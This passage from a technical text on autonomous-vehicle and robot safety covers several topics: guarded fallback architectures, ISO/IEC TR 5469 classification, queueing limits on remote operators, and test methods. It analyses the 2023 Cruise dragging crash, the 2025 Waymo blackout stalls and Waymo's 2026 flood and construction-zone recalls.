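As the shuttle approaches the level crossing, its escape plan is at first to stop before the line. Once it is closer than 11.7 metres, it can no longer stop in time, so it may continue only if it has another escape plan, such as crossing at 2 metres per second on lidar alone and stopping on the far side. If the crossing and the shuttle together measure 13 metres, this takes 6.5 seconds, and the controller must confirm that no train will arrive in that time. If a bus is blocking the exit, the shuttle has no second escape plan, so it waits before the line even though all its parts are working.

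The argument has two weak points. The detector may have been wrong for a moment before the monitor flagged the error, so the escape plan must allow for errors in its starting point. The argument also depends on other people behaving within the limits the engineers assumed, as with Simplex.

### A four-step ladder for robots

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work for a Chinese control technology company, built a similar check for robots in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*. A learned model ranks up to 16 possible movements at a time by likely progress and risk. A "shield" with no learned parts then rejects every movement that breaks any of eight rules. One rule is that after the next short movement, the robot must still be able to perform a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. The learned model can reorder the permitted movements but can't add to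 them.

If the shield rejects everything, the robot goes down a ladder of fallbacks:

1. Stop, using the verified braking manoeuvre.
2. Recover, by reversing to the last position in which it had a permitted movement.
3. Replan, with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a human to take over remotely, and save the data for later analysis.

Zhong and colleagues write that the robot tries these four steps in order until one succeeds. Read literally, this means the robot would never get past the first step, stopping, because that is supposed to always be possible. The stop is better read as the fallback, and the other three steps as ways to get the robot working again.

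They tested the design in a simulator, with 600 attempts at robot-arm tasks for each configuration.

| Configuration | Collisions | Tasks completed | Robot stuck | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 18% | 54% | 12% | 0% |
| With a one-step collision check | 11% | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| With the full shield | 4% | 55% | 17% | 11% |
| With the full shield and learned ranking | 3% | 62% | 9% | 8% |

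The full shield prevented far more collisions than the one-step check, which supports checking more than one step ahead. But the braking rule was only one of the shield's additions, so the experiment doesn't show how much that rule contributed. The learned ranking made the robot more useful and less likely to get stuck. It had no clear effect on collisions, since the difference between 4 and 3 per cent is only about six attempts in 600.

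Even in the remaining 3 per cent of attempts, every movement had passed the shield or belonged to a fallback. Zhong and colleagues say their guarantee covers only hazards in the shield's model of the robot and its surroundings. They have not tested the full system on a real robot, where that model would probably be less accurate.

The timings support keeping the learned parts out of the safety path. On the robot's own computer, the shield took 14 milliseconds and a complete decision took 590. At its speed, the shuttle would travel 0.1 metres in the first interval and 4.1 metres in the second.

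The fallback ladder would need changes before it could be used on the shuttle. The shuttle's hazard log includes a cyclist close behind, so reversing would need its own row in the log and probably a rear sensor.

### Guarded architectures

Simplex and the shield are both what Bloomfield and Rushby call guarded architectures, in which a separate guard makes the system safe while engineers assume little or nothing about the learned component. If the guard doesn't itself rely on AI, engineers can check it with conventional methods. A drone that must stay within a certain block of airspace is an easy case, because ordinary navigation and guidance systems can locate it and turn it back.

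Fallbacks are harder to design for cars. In a common design, the guard uses the same picture of the surroundings as the learned system. It can catch a bad decision, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, but it can't respond to a pedestrian that the perception software has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that engineers can verify such a guard's logic but can't show that the whole system is safe.

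One recommended design has several layers, as in a nuclear power station. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes early to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system is the last resort. Only the shutdown system needs the highest level of proof, and the limitation system keeps shutdowns rare. In a car, the AI driving system might identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer, also using AI, could change lanes earlier so that the passengers aren't jolted.

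Another suggestion is to fit several simple guards and have a verified detector select between them. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might be a camera system that monitors the road further ahead without AI and slows the vehicle. Each guard is easier to verify because it has a narrower job, but the designers must also verify the detector.

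In a hybrid design proposed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers decide before take-off which inputs will use the fallback. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in very large tables, which neural networks can imitate using much less memory. The hybrid uses the networks only for inputs where engineers have proved that their advice is acceptable, and the original tables for the rest, so it doesn't need a monitor to detect the networks' mistakes in flight. The method suits ACAS Xu because its inputs are a few numbers, such as distance, direction and speed, and the tables already supply answers to compare with. The shuttle's detector takes in whole images and has no such table.

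### AI inside a safety function, and AI with a guard

ISO/IEC separate two situations in TR 5469 that are easy to confuse. In one, AI is part of the safety function, as when the shuttle relies on its detector to stop for people. In the other, a conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls, as when the lidar unit brakes using ordinary software. (The report also covers AI that helps engineers design safety functions.)

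The report's example classification combines how a system uses AI with how well engineers can check it. The usage levels are:

- **A:** the AI works within the safety-related system, either with automated decisions (A1) or without them, for example in diagnostics (A2).
- **B:** engineers use the AI only during development.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
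- **D:** the AI is so well separated that it can't affect the safety function.

Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. At level D, where the AI is separated from the safety function, existing safety concepts are enough for all three classes. At every other level, Class III has no recognised route to approval, so manufacturers have a strong reason to separate the AI from the safety function.

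The shuttle's company should treat its detector as part of the safety function, at level A1, because it needs the detector to reach its target of 10⁻⁶ collisions an hour. Level C is for AI whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk, so the detector does not belong there, even though the lidar unit does the emergency braking. With two conflicts an hour and no help from the detector, the lidar unit could fail in at most one conflict in two million. If the detector misses only one person in 10,000, as the company assumes, that limit rises to the one in 200 worked out earlier.

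TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow it. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and the *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, Germany's standards body, lists it as a project that began in February 2025. Part 2 will contain the guidance, and ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes it as the work of a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the committees publish the series, manufacturers have no finished specification to meet and must justify each design individually.

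### Whether the backup needs the same perception

A serious objection to all these designs is that perception is often the hard part of driving, and a simple controller that doesn't detect a pedestrian in the road will not brake. If the backup needs its own learned detector, it may be no easier to trust than the system it replaces. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They describe a choice between guards without AI, whose interventions are crude and perhaps unacceptable, and guards with AI, which nobody can yet verify properly.

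A backup can often work with much less information than the main system. The shuttle's detector has to find people and work out where each one is going, while the lidar unit only has to detect solid objects in the strip of road ahead, without distinguishing a child from a dustbin. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from nuclear plants, where protection systems monitor pressure, temperature and flow instead of sensing the core in detail.

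This reply works better for some hazards than for others. Bloomfield and Rushby mention tests by the American Automobile Association in which cars' automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. They also give the opposing view that the many possible causes hardly matter in the last second, because the only responses left are braking and swerving. For a shuttle at 7 metres per second, braking is nearly always right. The choice is harder for a car at motorway speed, and its simple guard would have to detect hazards from much further away.

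How much a backup needs to perceive also depends on the safe state. To stop in its lane, the shuttle needs to sense the next 12 metres of road. To pull over, it also needs to detect whether the kerb is free and whether a cyclist is alongside. Stopping in the lane makes the backup easier to verify but leaves an obstacle in the traffic. On this quiet loop, stopping in the lane is probably the better choice everywhere except on the crossing.

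Adding a second learned detector is a weaker solution. The shuttle can brake if the two disagree, but engineers have no practical way to show that both detectors won't miss the same person. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some scenes are hard to interpret, and that new ones seem to keep turning up however many developers collect. They would use the second detector to reduce emergency stops, and rely on a conventional guard for the safety claim.

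The objection applies most directly to the shuttle in heavy rain, which impairs the lidar as well as the camera. The engineers can't improve the backup's sensing, but they can make its task easier by slowing the shuttle. Suppose tests show that the lidar still reliably detects a person three metres away in the heaviest rain. With a half-second delay, the shuttle can stop within three metres from a speed of 3 metres per second. When the rain gauge reaches its threshold, the shuttle can therefore slow to that speed, continue to the next stop and let its passengers off. If the tests don't show reliable detection at three metres, the shuttle has to stop where it is, unless it is on the crossing.

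## How fallbacks fail

A fallback is itself a manoeuvre, so it can hurt people even when every part of it works as designed. In San Francisco in 2023, for example, a driverless car moved when it should have stayed where it was. The opposite happened in 2025, when hundreds of driverless cars in the city failed to move. Fallbacks that rely on a person can also fail because the person isn't ready.

### The car that pulled over

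At about 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

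The most detailed account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the report's timelines into one. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres before the point of contact |
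| −0.25 | Robotaxi sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h; its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi sets off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it stop |
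| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest |

The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The car then dragged the woman about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Two mistakes combined to produce the second movement. The software worked out the place of impact from its tracking data just before contact. By then the woman was so low and close that the lidars could detect little more than one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. After a frontal impact with her it would have made an emergency stop. For a side impact it chose a milder response, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and looked for a better one. As a fault tree:

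*car moves off = impact judged to be at the side AND lane edge wrong on the map*

Recognising the woman as a pedestrian would not have changed the decision, because when making it the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user. The vehicle therefore moved even though its software had in effect allowed for the possibility that it might have hit a person. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman attributes the behaviour to functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers.

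The car stopped dragging the woman only by luck, when the effect of her legs on a wheel triggered a monitor for mechanical trouble. Without that, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres. Her lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them.

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry objectively minimal risk. Koopman's main objection is that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath. He argues that a short wait for remote staff would be justified. He suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking streets had encouraged designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

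The cost rule used earlier for monitors supports Koopman. Suppose blocking a lane for a minute costs €50 and driving over a trapped person costs €1 million. The car should then move only if the probability that someone is underneath it is below about one in 20,000. Sensors that can hardly detect anything under the car cannot justify that much confidence just after a collision.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided the woman. Exponent calculates that it could have if it had started braking when she landed in its lane. Yet Exponent's summary says that hitting her might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision two seconds earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Koopman relies on the first.

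The woman suffered severe injuries. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. The remote staff described the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise took about two hours to raise it to its highest severity level. By the time Cruise briefed regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees had been told about the dragging, but nobody pointed it out to the regulators. Cruise meant to rely on a video to show it, but poor internet connections probably kept several of the officials from seeing the video properly.

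California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, cut 24 per cent of its workforce and recalled 950 vehicles. It told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its new software would have kept the car still. The company eventually shut down, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

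Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and did not review the company's safety processes. Koopman advises readers to assume that both parts of the report present Cruise as favourably as possible. That caution matters most for the account of the disclosures, because the sequence of movements comes from recorded vehicle data and is damaging to Cruise, so the company had no obvious reason to invent it.

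### The night the cars waited

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1.09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

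Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark signals, meaning traffic lights that had lost power, as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The staff send advice but do not drive the car, which normally proceeds once it has the advice. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog that left cars waiting at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service that evening and instructed the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves.

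SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in San Francisco. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data lists 1,593 stoppages, and quotes a spokesperson as saying that just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The 1,500 figure therefore counts stoppages, roughly two for every car that entered the area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, so the total excludes shorter delays.

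Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is compatible with the city's complaints, because a car that waited ten minutes and then crossed could count as both a successful crossing and a stoppage.

According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and the city's first responders removed at least two themselves. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

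The emergency services had a fallback too, a Waymo hotline for first responders. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A city supervisor contrasted this with the 30 seconds that he said the law requires. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the same surge slowed both the cars' source of help and the city's means of getting the cars moved. The mayor eventually reached Waymo's chief executive directly.

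### Why help runs out

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can fail for a fleet. Suppose the shuttle company has 100 shuttles and five remote operators, and answering a request takes one minute. On an ordinary day, each shuttle drives for an hour between requests. One or two shuttles are stopped at any moment, and almost none has to wait for a free operator.

In a blackout, each shuttle drives for only ten minutes before it needs help again. A single shuttle with an operator to itself would still manage well, standing still for one minute in every eleven. But 100 shuttles would need about nine answers a minute, and five operators can give only five. The queue grows until so many shuttles are waiting that the rest produce no more than five requests a minute:

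shuttles moving = 5 answers a minute × 10 minutes = 50

The other 50 shuttles are stopped in the street, where five are receiving an answer and 45 are waiting about nine minutes for one. With 200 shuttles and the same five operators, 50 would still be moving, and the extra 100 would add to the queue, leaving 150 stopped.

Congestion makes this worse. If the video shows heavy traffic and each answer takes two minutes instead of one, only 25 of the original 100 shuttles keep moving. Unless the company sorts requests by urgency, a shuttle that blocks a fire engine waits nine minutes in the queue behind shuttles that aren't blocking anyone.

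The company can double its staff or halve the number of requests. Either would bring demand only just within capacity, so requests would still queue at busy times.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That number alone is not enough for the model, because Waymo has not published how often its cars asked for help or how long each answer took. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a state hearing in January 2026 the company declined to give even the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets. In March it still would not tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

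### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the demand for human help. It can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights without requesting help. It has also given its hotline staff more training and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Given the arithmetic above, these measures are sensible, and they are faster to put in place than a large reserve of trained people.

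However, the first measure removes a human check. Little is lost if the remote staff nearly always agreed with the car, but if they sometimes stopped it from making a mistake, the company has accepted some risk of collision to reduce obstruction. Waymo's account of the outage gives no figure for how often a check changed the car's decision, which an outsider would need to judge the change.

Critics doubt that a fix for dark traffic signals goes far enough. Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable" and is more worried about an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, pointed out that California often loses power. Koopman and Cummings told Reuters that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, and Cummings wants regulators to require backup remote operations. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew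 Wansley and his co-author had proposed requiring companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considers several explanations that would need different remedies. The local network might have failed, leaving the cars unable to reach staff. Staff might have sent advice that the cars' own software rejected. Or the company might have managed its queue badly, making delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, fits the last two possibilities best. Several experts initially suspected the network, but Waymo's published account does not mention lost communications.

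Smith also questions whether the cars had the automatic fallback that Level 4 requires. He argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label if a car merely pauses in a live lane until somebody answers, in a way a human driver would not. He has been pressing for a minimum standard in the definition of a minimal risk condition, since many bad places to stop would meet the current definition.

The critics have the stronger case on planning, because an outage large enough to cut power to traffic signals can also disable the phone masts. A message telling the fleet about the outage is then as hard to deliver as a remote assistant's answer. Waymo's remedy would work best if each car could detect a regional outage by itself, for example after encountering several junctions in a row with unlit signals.

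### People who are not ready

The queueing model assumed that a free operator starts work at once. Real people first have to notice the request and understand the scene.

Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash gives baseline response times for people who are already driving. It divides a response into detecting something, identifying it as a hazard, deciding what to do and acting. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. If a person appears 15 metres ahead of the shuttle, full braking has to begin within 0.97 seconds, so even a 1.1-second response is too slow.

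Taking over from automation usually requires more, because the driver may first have to put down a phone and look up. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening (*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been occupied with another task. A meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device. Times also tended to vary more between individuals where the average was longer.

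For a fallback, the spread of response times matters more than the average. A design that allows 2.7 seconds would give many ordinary drivers too little time, and the slower drivers are the ones it has to protect. These studies also generally measure only the time until the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or braking. A driver can grab the wheel quickly without having noticed a lorry in the next lane.

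UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It adds a second fallback in case the driver is slow to respond. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it starts a manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

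Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in these experiments, but the one who took 25.7 seconds would have depended on the automatic stop. The car must also detect that it will need help ten seconds in advance, which is 361 metres at 130 km/h. This is feasible for the end of a motorway, but the system has to handle a sudden obstacle itself. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the regulation reduces the consequences of a driver not taking over in time but does not remove them.

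People also struggle to stay alert during long, uneventful tasks. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. The operator in the Tempe crash, who was looking at her phone, had a similarly uneventful task. Remote staff may have too little to do on most days and far too much in a blackout.

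A quick response doesn't help if the vehicle acts before the response arrives. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, faster than many drivers in the simulator, but the car was already moving for some of that time.

### Rows for the fallback itself

Each of these cases would have been hard to find in a hazard log that listed fallbacks only as remedies. In the shuttle's log, the fallback is to stop and call the remote operator, who is assumed to be available. A layers-of-protection worksheet that gives human intervention a fixed failure probability, such as 0.1, relies on the same assumption. But the failure probability rises when the number of demands does. In the illustrative blackout, the average wait is nine minutes, so the failure probability is close to 1 for a shuttle that needs an answer within two.

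The shuttle's operational design domain makes simultaneous demand quite likely. It requires working street lamps after dark, so one power cut on a winter evening would put all 100 shuttles outside their domain at the same moment. The same power cut could disable the radio masts. The engineers therefore add rows in which the fallback is the source of the hazard (illustrative):

| Hazard created by the fallback | How it could happen | New requirement |
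|---|---|---|
| Shuttle moves after hitting somebody | Software misjudges the impact; the person is under the body, where the lidar can't detect them | Stay at rest after any contact until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath |
| Many shuttles stand in the road at once | A power cut puts the whole fleet outside its domain | Each shuttle crawls to a stopping place on its own lidar; operators answer calls in order of danger |
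| Shuttle waits for an answer that cannot come | The radio link fails, perhaps in the same power cut | Each shuttle carries its stopping places on board and never needs a message to leave the level crossing |
| Operator restarts a shuttle without understanding the scene | Long quiet shift; the video begins after the event | Show the seconds before the stop; the shuttle remains safe for as long as nobody answers |

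Driving at a crawl using lidar is a new fallback and needs its own test of whether the lidar can detect people well enough at that speed in the dark.

The first and third rows conflict if the shuttle hits somebody on the level crossing. If it stays, a train may hit it, and if it drives off, it may drag the person underneath. A rule that covers only the shuttle can't resolve this conflict. The company could have any collision on the crossing trigger an automatic warning to the railway's signallers, over a link with its own power supply, so that they can stop the trains while the shuttle stays put.

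## How fallbacks are tested and the hazard log revised

Each of the new rows in the shuttle's hazard log ends in a requirement, and the company still has to show that the shuttle meets it. Ordinary driving provides little evidence, because a good fallback rarely has to run. The engineers therefore have to create the failures themselves. (All the shuttle's figures are still illustrative.)

### Causing failures on purpose

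In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and check that the system responds as the hazard log requires. Before the test, they decide which fault to introduce, when to introduce it and what counts as a pass.

| Injected fault | Moment | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Camera cable unplugged | At 7 m/s on an ordinary street | Shuttle stops in its lane |
| Camera repeats an old picture of an empty road | At 7 m/s with a dummy ahead | Lidar unit stops the shuttle short of the dummy |
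| Detector crashes | On the level crossing | Shuttle drives off at walking pace, then stops |
| Radio link cut | At rest after touching a dummy | Shuttle stays where it is |

The repeated picture is a harder test than the unplugged cable, because the detector keeps sending reports and nothing seems broken. Where the engineers introduce the fault also matters. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), points out that an early error can alter the inputs, internal states and decisions that later stages depend on. If the engineers just tell the braking controller that the road is empty, they won't find out how an old picture affects its record of where people are.

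Some tests have to reproduce the cause of a fault as well as the fault itself, so the team also needs runs with water sprays that simulate heavy rain.

Other tests take the shuttle outside its operational design domain. In a simulator, the street lamps can go out halfway round the loop, or the rain can rise from 5 to 15 mm an hour in two minutes. The shuttle has to detect that it has left its domain while its sensors still work well enough for it to reach a safe state. Twenty levels of rain, 20 of light and ten speeds make 4,000 combinations, which a computer can run overnight. The team should then repeat the worst few dozen on a track, because simulated sensor readings are often cleaner than real ones.

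### The slowest stop and the slowest operator

To find the longest stopping distance, the engineers test with ten passengers' weight on board, cold brakes, a downhill slope and a busy computer. If the delay rises from 0.5 to 0.65 seconds and braking weakens from 3 to 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 14.4 metres to stop from 7 metres per second, just within the 15 metres at which the trigger fires. On wet leaves, the trigger fires too late even with the shorter delay. With the longer delay, the company would have to limit the shuttle to about 6.5 metres per second when leaves are on the ground.

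Tests alone can't establish a maximum stopping time. If the slowest of 60 independent runs takes 3.5 seconds, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about one stop in 20 would take longer in the same conditions. To get a firm upper limit, they have to build it into the design, for example with a timer that applies the brakes if the computer has not finished its calculation within 0.1 seconds.

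Remote operators need unannounced drills, including some in the last hour of a night shift. Response time should be measured until the operator gives the right command, so that a quick wrong answer earns no credit. In some drills, the right answer must be to refuse, because if restarting the shuttle is correct in all 40 drills, an operator who approves everything without looking gets a perfect score. The company should also test operators with 50 requests at once, as might happen in a power cut.

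### What to measure

**Time to safe state** runs from the start of the hazard until the shuttle reaches its safe state. Starting the clock only when the monitor reacts would leave out the monitor's own delay. For a missed pedestrian, the time is about three seconds. In heavy rain, the shuttle slows to 3 metres per second and continues to the next stop, which takes over two minutes if the stop is 400 metres away. The company should report the slowest results for each hazard.

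A company should report fallback frequency alongside the harm rate, because it can improve either number by making the other worse. For example, if one emergency stop in 50 makes a standing passenger fall, 100 stops would cause about two falls.

| Trigger | Emergency stops per 1,000 hours | Pedestrians hit per million hours | Passenger falls per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 20 | 40 |
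| More sensitive | 20 | 5 | 400 |

Anyone who saw only the third column would approve the new trigger. It might still be the right choice, since a fall is usually less serious than a collision, but the company has to be aware of both risks when it decides.

The remaining measure is **the share of critical hazards whose protection rests on the learned component**. For every row that could involve a death, the team asks whether anything else would prevent the harm if the detector gave the worst possible output. If the shuttle has 12 such rows and nothing else would prevent the harm in three of them, the share is 25 per cent. One of the three might be a police officer's hand signal, which the lidar can't interpret. The team should list the rows as well as the percentage, because splitting one row into four would change the share even though the shuttle stayed the same. A row can also pass this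 test and still depend on the detector's performance. The lidar protects the man in front of the low sun, but the company meets its target only if the lidar is seldom needed as a backup.

### From test results to a safety case

The results then go into the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

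| Part | Shuttle example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its stated conditions, the shuttle stops short of at least 99.5 per cent of the people its detector misses |
| Argument | The lidar unit works without the camera, brakes in time, and copes with the known causes that could impair both sensors |
| Evidence | Staged misses, injected faults, runs under water sprays, the longest measured delay |

Writing the claim out this way makes its gaps easier to find. For example, it needs about 600 staged misses, but the hazard log lists only 60 planned track runs.

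In conventional engineering, Lee and colleagues explain, the safety case changes little between validation and the next design change. AI systems are less stable, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and an outside supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it. Lee and colleagues want the safety case to be updated continuously with new results from testing and monitoring. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't show how well this works for vehicles. For the shuttle, a sensible first step is to label every test result with the detector version, sensors and route it applies to. When the company retrains the detector, the engineers can then find the claims that are no longer supported.

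### A flood, followed through service

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down but drove on, and the flood swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads after detecting water that might be too deep to cross.

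Waymo restricted the cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The company had no permanent repair, and NHTSA told it to describe one in an amended filing.

Despite the April restrictions, a downpour in Atlanta stranded another empty Waymo car on 20 May, as Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports. A journalist's robotaxi drove through flooded streets several times that day before leaving her stranded. Waymo had applied the restrictions to every recalled vehicle, so the restrictions either did not cover those streets at the time or failed to keep the cars off them.

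Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and, because of the forecast, four cities in Texas. On 18 November, robotaxis that couldn't get through flooded streets in San Francisco caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused service there too (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused Bay Area rides again, this time before the forecast storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

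### Narrowing the domain for a whole fleet

Each of these suspensions narrowed the operational design domain of Waymo's fleet, which works as a fallback. The trigger is a forecast or a first incident, and the safe state is a parked car. A warning of heavy rain is enough, so the company does not need to judge how deep the water is on a particular street at night. Waymo can also act within hours, because the restriction requires no new driving software. Suppose the shuttle fleet meets one flooded street a week and a repair takes ten weeks. A restriction that covers nine in ten of the floods would reduce the number of encounters during the repair from ten to one.

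The protection depends on how good the prediction is, as the Atlanta cars showed. It also moves some risk elsewhere. If a company takes its cars off motorways, some trips move to streets with more pedestrians. A restriction that starts mid-journey also has to leave the cars somewhere safe. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, and a storm warning should not have the same effect.

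### Closed lanes, before and after the repair

Waymo's other main problem in 2026 was closed freeway lanes. The entries up to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn incident counts from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix: cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
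| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
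| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles, with no repair ready |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and followed the 13 incidents of April and May. The incidents in Phoenix and near San Francisco had partly different causes. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs. Near San Francisco, the software sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone. Fixing sign recognition would not necessarily have prevented the San Francisco incidents, which is why the shuttle's log has a separate row for each causal scenario. The June software addressed both causes and made the cars slow down if they might already be in a construction zone.

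The repair evidently did not remove the hazard. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that the November incidents followed the corrective actions taken after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The counts were similar, with 13 incidents in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, but the rate per mile could have risen or fallen because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring.

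Waymo stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets too. The California ban will last until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work, so this time an outside body decides when the restriction ends.

### Hand signals and smoke

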